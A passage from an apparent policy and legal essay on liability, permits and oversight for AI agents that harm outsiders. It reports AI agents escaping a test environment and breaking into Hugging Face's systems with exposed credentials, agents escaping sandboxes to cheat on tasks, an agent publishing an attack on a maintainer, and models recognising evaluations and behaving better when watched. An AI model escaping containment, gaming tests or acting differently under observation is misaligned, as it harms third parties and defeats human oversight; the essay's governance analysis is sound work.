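Anthropic had earlier reported similar behavior, with agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. These cases suggest the July attack was not a freak event, although none of them seems to have reached the same scale.

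The independent investigation does not establish how much OpenAI should have known. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on July 7 to 13, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The most important warnings came before that period, so the public knows about them mainly from OpenAI, which missed them.

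### Whether isolation was reasonable care

OpenAI can argue that it took the standard precaution. It built an environment meant to contain the agents, restricted their connections and installed monitoring tools. A precaution can fail without anyone being negligent, because reasonable care does not always prevent harm. If agents had broken out for the first time on July 8, through a flaw no engineer could have known about, OpenAI would have had a strong defense.

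But a company can rely on isolation only while it has good reason to believe the isolation works. The drone crew in Orlando had a working geofence, but it was in the wrong place. OpenAI's environment had already failed by July 5. The company fixed the problems it had found and restarted the test, and the agents got out another way. A careful company would probably have waited to restart it until a separate team had tried and failed to break the repaired environment.

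OpenAI had other precautions available, some of which it adopted within days of the attack. It could have blocked all outside connections for this test, as it initially did on July 20. It could also have used the automated reviewer that checks agents' actions in its commercial products. When OpenAI ran that reviewer on records from the attack, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. This doesn't show how many harmless actions it would flag in ordinary use, and too many false alarms might have led staff to ignore it.

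OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards, because a test cannot measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to attack anything. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in ChatGPT made them more than 100 times less likely to compromise the infrastructure around the test, but using them might also have changed the results. A reviewer that only watches the agent and alerts a person does not change the agent's abilities, so turning it off does little to improve the test.

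OpenAI might also argue that the victims were careless, since the agents used credentials that people had left exposed online and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. This argument has similar limits to the one about Elaine Herzberg's illegal crossing in Tempe. It might reduce the damages, but exposed credentials are common, and a company testing agents that search for them has to expect the agents to find some.

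On the published facts, Hugging Face would have a good negligence case, mostly because OpenAI resumed testing on July 7. The case would be far weaker if the first escape had caused the damage.

### Strict liability for safety tests

Strict liability would cover that first escape too. The factors the Washington Supreme Court used for fireworks give some support for applying it here. Few companies run highly capable agents with their safeguards off. A break-in can do great damage if it reaches a hospital or a power company. Care can't remove all the risk, and OpenAI advises organizations never to assume that any single security control is fully robust. But the tests have considerable value to the public, and a cybersecurity test may pose little danger if its environment has no outside connection. American courts have mostly applied the doctrine to physical dangers, so a judge would have to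 extend it.

The practical argument for strict liability is that victims can't easily get evidence of carelessness. OpenAI holds the logs, and according to California it answered subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. If a state attorney general has trouble finding out what went wrong, a small business whose server an agent damaged has almost no chance of proving its case.

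The main objection to making developers pay for the damage their tests cause is that they would test less. They use these tests to learn what a model can do before release and to decide which safeguards it needs. An example with invented figures shows when they would still test. Suppose a test has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 million of damage to outsiders, so the expected damage is $100,000. Better isolation costs $50,000 and cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000, which lowers the expected damage to $10,000. A company that has to pay for the damage will buy the isolation, because it costs less than the $90,000 it saves. The company will still run the test if the results are worth more to it than $60,000, the cost of the isolation plus the remaining expected damage.

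Under negligence law, the company might buy the same isolation, but outsiders would bear the remaining $10,000. Strict liability makes the company pay it. That cost would rarely deter a large developer, but it could deter a university team or a nonprofit whose test is very valuable to the public but earns no money. Such a team might need insurance or public funding.

A strict liability rule that applied only to tests would also discourage testing. A developer that tested first would pay for every escape, while one that skipped the test and released a dangerous model might pay nothing when a customer's agent broke into somebody's server. Strict liability for tests therefore makes sense only if developers also face serious liability for what they release, or cannot release a model without testing it.

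The public-benefit defense is also weaker than it sounds for the July attack. The model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Testing it may have taught OpenAI something about later models, but it was not the last check before a product reached the public.

The best case is for a narrow rule that makes the tester pay an outside victim's investigation and repair costs without proof of fault, but still requires carelessness or deception for fines and larger damages. Hugging Face could then recover its costs without a long dispute about what OpenAI knew on July 5. The tester would also owe little if its agents did little damage, so it would have a reason to tell victims quickly, before the damage grows. It might still stay silent about a break-in the victim has not noticed, so the rule would need a separate penalty for late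 notice.

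## Permits, barriers and prior tests for AI agents

Under strict liability, an outsider like Hugging Face would receive compensation only after agents had broken in. Permits, exclusion zones and prior tests are meant to prevent the harm, and researchers, companies and lawmakers have begun to adapt all three to AI agents. The adapted versions offer less protection because engineers designed the originals for machines that are in one place at a time.

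### Exclusion zones made of software

The strictest zone for an agent is an isolated test environment, which developers can fill with imitations of the outside world. WebArena, which Shuyan Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, contains a working imitation of an online shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. If an agent insults a maintainer there, no real person receives the insult. Volunteers could play the people an agent writes to, so that developers also learn how humans react.

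An agent needs some access to the real internet to do useful work. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), the OpenAI researchers Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and colleagues suggested restricting the actions an agent can take and requiring a person's approval for the most consequential ones. An operator can restrict the agent's actions with a list of permitted sites, a list of permitted actions on each site, and limits on spending and messages.

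A list of sites an agent may use is too coarse by itself. On a code-hosting site, reading public code disturbs nobody, submitting a change takes up a volunteer's time, and a post about that volunteer can damage their reputation. The owner of the agent that published an attack on matplotlib's Scott Shambaugh could have let it read freely, held its submissions for approval and blocked posts about named people. A spending limit would not have protected Shambaugh, because posting is free.

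### Counting messages instead of meters

A fence around a stage protects bystanders because the robot is behind it and has limited reach. An AI agent can run as many copies on different computers, and restricting one copy does not restrict the others. It also acts at a distance, so people far away are no safer than people nearby.

Stopping works differently too. A humanoid may fall over when it stops, while an agent has no momentum and can usually stop safely between two actions. But stopping it doesn't recall the messages it has already sent. The useful measure is therefore how many actions the agents take before someone stops them:

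messages sent = number of copies × messages per copy per hour × hours until the stop

Suppose an operator takes half an hour to notice a fault and shut everything down.

| Copies | Sending limit | Messages before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per hour | 5 |
| 27 | 10 per hour each | 135 |
| 1,000 | 10 per hour each | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 per hour in total | 50 |

A limit on sending messages is an agent's closest equivalent to a speed limit, but it has to apply to all copies of the agent combined. The operator could also hold every message for an hour before it goes out, so that in this example somebody could cancel them all.

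These limits work for actions that do little harm individually. But a single break-in or false accusation can be serious, so an operator needs to block such actions or review them beforehand, however rare they are.

### How a site can refuse an agent

Website owners already have a way to ask automated programs to stay out. In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed what became robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a site such programs should not visit. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published a formal version in 2022 and stated in it that the rules are not a form of access authorization. An agent can read the file and still visit the parts of the site it lists. Email inboxes have no such file.

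A site has to recognize an agent before it can block it. The internet company Cloudflare has promoted a method called Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its requests cryptographically so that a site can check who sent them. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Alan Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest separate channels for agent traffic, which a site could close without shutting out human visitors. Both methods work only if agents use them, and an agent that controls an ordinary web browser may look like a person.

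Opting out also takes work from the bystander. A volunteer maintainer would have to learn about each new opt-out scheme and set it up correctly. An opt-in rule would let agents write only to people who have said they accept such messages. This would respect consent better, but it would make it harder for a new service to reach anyone.

### Utah's prescribing permit

Utah has a working example of a permit that loosens in stages. On October 5, 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay $4.99, enter their medical history and upload photos of their faces. The system can prescribe only approved topical treatments, and it passes difficult cases to a clinician.

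| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | About the next 500 | Reviews decisions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample each week |

Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

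The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the state's general rules for pilots of clinical AI systems. A system ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it before they supervise it less closely. A system that misses a benchmark does not advance. The company may propose its own benchmarks, but the office and the professional regulator have to approve them, and the state publishes them. Each company files monthly reports, and the office verifies the main figures. Before it enrolls a patient, a company must have insurance that covers errors by the AI or show that it can pay for them itself. The state can end an agreement at any time.

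Utah tightened one of these permits after the pilot had begun. In this earlier pilot, software from a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The software could originally move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medications. If 250 faultless renewals were spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have only 25, and an error rate as high as 11 percent within a group would still be plausible. With 250 faultless renewals in one group, the highest plausible error rate for that group falls to about 1.2 percent.

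The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot in an April letter, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It strongly recommended suspending the program, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce noted in its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The board now has a working group that examines proposals before approval, and KSL reports that board members helped develop the Nolla pilot. From the start, anyone setting up permits for agents should consult the people who know the work.

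Checking only a sample of actions in the last stage is weak protection against rare errors. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians check about 10 percent of Doctronic's prescription renewals after the first ones in each group. At that rate, an error would occur ten times on average before one appeared in the sample. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but much less so for a message that accuses somebody of a crime.

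Utah's patients also choose to enroll and pay, and they can ask for a human clinician. People who receive an agent's emails do none of this, so a similar permit for agents would have to protect people who never signed up. Utah's permission also would not cover everyone an agent might contact. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state sandbox can waive state rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla's software needs federal approval as a medical device. An agent that writes to people in forty countries would raise the same problem in each country.

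### What would count as a mile

California decides whether a driverless car can move to the next permit stage partly by counting test miles, which roughly measure how much the car has exposed other people to risk. AI agents have no obvious equivalent. Hours of operation are a poor measure, because one agent may spend an hour reading while another sends 500 emails. Completed tasks vary even more, from renaming a file to negotiating a contract.

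The best candidate for the unit to count is an action that reaches an outsider, such as a message sent, a post published or a change made on somebody else's computer. A reviewer would count each kind separately, as Utah now does with groups of medications, because a thousand harmless calendar invitations don't show how an agent writes about named people. Attempts to leave the permitted area should count as failures even when the barrier stops them.

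By the earlier arithmetic for a clean record, if reviewers check 3,000 messages and find no serious fault, the true rate is probably below about one in 1,000. Even so, a fleet sending 100,000 messages a day could still send 100 harmful ones. A permit should therefore cap the number of messages at each stage and raise the cap only as the evidence grows.

The calculation also assumes that faults are independent and that the agent stays the same, and neither is quite true. Copies of an agent share the same weaknesses, so one misleading web page can cause them all to make the same mistake on the same day. A new model, new tool or new instructions can change an agent's behavior, and the operator would then have to repeat at least part of the count.

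### The European Union's rules for real-world tests

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on testing AI systems among the public. Article 57 requires each member state to provide a regulatory sandbox, where a developer and an authority agree on a plan to develop and test a system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The plan may include supervised real-world tests. Article 58 leaves the detailed procedures to the European Commission, and Article 59 covers the reuse of personal data. Authorities can suspend a test if nobody can reduce its risks, and developers remain liable for damage to third parties, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

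Article 60 covers real-world tests outside a sandbox. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The main conditions, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, resemble van de Poel's list for social experiments:

- The developer submits a plan that states the test's aims, methods, place, duration and population, and how staff will monitor it.
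- A national authority must approve the plan. In countries whose law permits it, 30 days of silence count as approval.
- Participants give informed consent, except in some police tests, and can withdraw at any time without a reason.
- Qualified people oversee the test, which lasts at most six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
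- The developer reports serious incidents and either reduces the danger immediately or suspends the test.

Under Article 61, participants must receive clear information about the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause them, before they consent (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*). Each registered test needs a unique number and the developer's contact details (Mishcon de Reya, *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems*). Tests in policing and border control go into a section of the register that the public cannot see.

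#### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed several of the Act's deadlines but kept the original date for the rules on real-world tests.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world tests under Article 60 | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| A working sandbox in every member state | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
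| Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Until December 2027, a company can sell a hiring system without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, but it needs approval to test that system in the real world before selling it. Some companies may therefore skip the test.

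The amendments also allow but do not require the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to set up an EU-wide sandbox. This sandbox could admit systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which would include many agents from the largest AI companies.

A new Article 60a lets countries permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery (including many robots). It keeps most of Article 60, including consent and incident reports, but omits the reversibility condition. The omission is realistic because a collision can't be reversed, but it removes a protection from the tests most likely to injure someone.

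### Whether a stranger is a "subject"

The Act gives the "subjects" of a test the right to give or refuse consent. It defines a subject as a person "who participates in testing in real-world conditions," but does not specify whether someone can participate without knowing it.

On a narrow reading, only people who enroll are subjects. This fits the ordinary meaning of "participate," and Article 61 requires consent before participation begins. A pedestrian or someone who receives an unexpected email would then be a third party, who can claim damages after an injury but has no right to refuse beforehand.

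The exception for police tests supports a broader reading of "subjects" that includes people who haven't enrolled in the test. It drops consent where asking for it would make the test impossible, as when police try out a system for picking faces out of a crowd. If people in the crowd weren't subjects, the law would hardly need an exception for them. The exception also requires that the test have no negative effect on "the subjects," which wouldn't protect anyone in the crowd if none of them were subjects.

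The broader reading is more convincing for people whom a system deliberately evaluates or contacts. Including everyone who might be hurt by accident would stretch the word too far, because a road test could then never begin. But excluding these people leaves their protection to the authority that reviews the plan, and Article 60 does not expressly require the plan to describe them.

### An agent that emails strangers

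The agent that thanked Rob Pike would not need approval under Article 60, because sending thank-you notes is not a high-risk use. The Act also requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but that rule does not limit how many strangers the system may write to. EU privacy law still restricts marketing emails and the use of personal data.

Suppose instead that a company wants to test a recruiting agent, which searches for programmers, emails them about jobs and ranks those who reply. The agent is probably high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems for recruiting and evaluating job candidates. The company's plan would have to state how many people the agent will contact, in which country and for how long. A reviewer could ask for a daily limit and for a person to read the first few hundred emails.

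Candidates whom the agent ranks are almost certainly subjects, so the company needs their consent. Whether programmers who only receive an email are also subjects depends on which reading of "subject" is correct. Under the broader reading, an employee would first have to write to each person and ask whether they are willing to hear from the agent. That is much easier than asking everyone on a street, because the company knows whom the agent will contact before it sends anything, so the usual objection that nobody can list the people affected doesn't apply.

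The company can reverse a bad ranking by putting a rejected candidate back on the list, but it cannot unsend an email. Article 60's reversibility rule covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, and it is unclear whether sending a message counts as a decision. An authority could address this by requiring human approval before messages leave the company.

Incident reporting would cover only serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Rejecting candidates because of their ethnicity could qualify, but an invented claim about a charity, like the one AI Village's agents spread about Heifer International, probably would not.

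The Act has a larger gap for tests that are supposed to stay isolated. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act does not apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, although tests in real-world conditions are not exempt. OpenAI's cybersecurity test was meant to take place in a closed environment, so a similar test in Europe would need no approved plan, even though its agents could do far more damage than a recruiting assistant if they escaped. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models require developers to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't require a permit for each test.

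### Identifiers and a person who answers

Victims can use their remedies only if they know whose agent harmed them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier, somewhat like a license plate, would mark a particular running copy of an agent and could lead to information about its developer, its operator and any past incidents. A 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues also proposes linking an agent to the legal identity of a person or company, so that someone can be held to account.

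A registry could keep the name of an agent's operator private and release it after a court order, as a vehicle registry can identify the owner of a car. It could also forward complaints to the operator immediately without revealing the name. Shambaugh could then have reached the owner of the matplotlib agent on the first day, and the agent might not have run for six more days.

An agent's identifier does little good if nobody responds when people report a problem. A useful rule would require the operator to name a contact who can pause the agent, and to respond within a set time. California already requires robotaxi companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. An hour might be enough for an agent that sends emails, but one that can change other people's computer systems needs someone on duty whenever it runs.

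Identifiers would have helped less against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents used stolen credentials, and an agent that has escaped its operator's control may not show an identifier. The researchers who posted secretly on Reddit would also have had a reason to omit identifiers. Identifiers mainly help with operators who are careless rather than dishonest, though sites could treat unidentified agents with more suspicion.

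### Duties, insurance and audits

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt compares AI agents with human employees and representatives. Delegating work to people is risky because they know more than the person who hired them, use their own judgment and may not be loyal. Employers respond by designing incentives, monitoring the work and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts these methods will work well on software that acts very fast, in great numbers and for reasons people cannot easily interpret. He argues for new technical and legal arrangements based on the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability.

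The most important legal duty for protecting bystanders would be one that operators cannot escape by ignoring what their agents do. The law could require anyone who lets an agent contact strangers to set limits, keep logs, check on it regularly and stop it after a credible complaint. An operator who never read what the agent published would then have broken that duty. Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI similarly wrote that at least one person or organization should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes.

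Compulsory insurance would ensure that the operator can pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed it for developers of dangerous AI systems, as part of a wider plan for strict liability. Insurers would have their own reason to ask about isolation and message limits before setting a price. But insurance pays only for harm the law recognizes, so it would cover Hugging Face's repairs if OpenAI were liable for them, but not Pike's lost time. Insurers also have few past claims to work from, so their first prices will be guesses.

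Outside audits are closer to becoming routine. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have standards to apply. An auditor could still check whether anyone outside the testing team has tried to break out of the test environment. The commitment is voluntary, and a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

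Few of these protections bind the operator of an ordinary agent:

| Protection | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and consent for EU real-world tests | Law | Developers testing high-risk systems |
| EU-wide sandbox | Optional under EU law | Developers who apply, if it opens |
| Staged review and insurance in Utah | Terms of agreements made under state law | Companies in the pilots |
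| Outside auditors | Voluntary commitment | Six companies |
| robots.txt | Voluntary standard | Programs that choose to obey it |
| Action lists and message limits | Voluntary practice | Operators who adopt them |
| Agent identifiers and a reachable contact | Proposal | Nobody is required to comply |
| Compulsory insurance for agents | Proposal | Nobody is required to comply |

### Small developers and open models

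A permit costs a student or a small nonprofit proportionally more than it costs OpenAI. Large companies might welcome rules that keep competitors out. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by tying the requirements to what an agent can do to outsiders. An agent that only reads public pages, or sends ten messages a day to people who agreed to receive them, would need no permit.

Staged review is also practical at a small scale. If a person takes two minutes to read a message, checking 3,000 messages takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The EU gives smaller companies priority access to any sandbox that the AI Office may create. Insurance is harder to scale down because a small operator can cause a large loss. A public fund might have to cover some noncommercial research.

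A more difficult objection is that anyone can download and run open-weight models, and no authority can withdraw a permit from a model already on thousands of private computers. Removing such models would also take them away from defenders, including Hugging Face, which used one to analyze the attack on its systems when commercial models refused to help.

Regulators can still reach the person who runs the agent, and often the companies that provide its email account, payment card or rented computers. Those companies could ask for an identifier before letting an agent send thousands of messages. This would stop many careless operators, but not a determined one who uses stolen accounts and a computer at home. No permit scheme deals well with that kind of operator, so sites would still need ordinary security.

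### False confidence from tests

A permit can make people less careful if they read it as proof of safety. Utah's AI office says that taking part in its sandbox is not a state endorsement, but a patient may still assume the state has approved the product. Bressman (2026) calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*.

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI agent may also detect that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish transcripts of evaluations from those of real use, although less reliably than people could. A model that behaves better when it detects an evaluation will look safer than it is.

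Utah's method partly answers this objection. Physicians there review decisions about real patients, and keep checking samples after the system starts prescribing by itself. Similarly, an operator could have people read the agent's real messages before they go out, and keep checking a random selection after loosening control. The agent should get no sign of which messages will be checked. These checks cannot show how the agent would behave in a situation that has not come up yet, so the limits on what it can reach have to stay in place after it passes.
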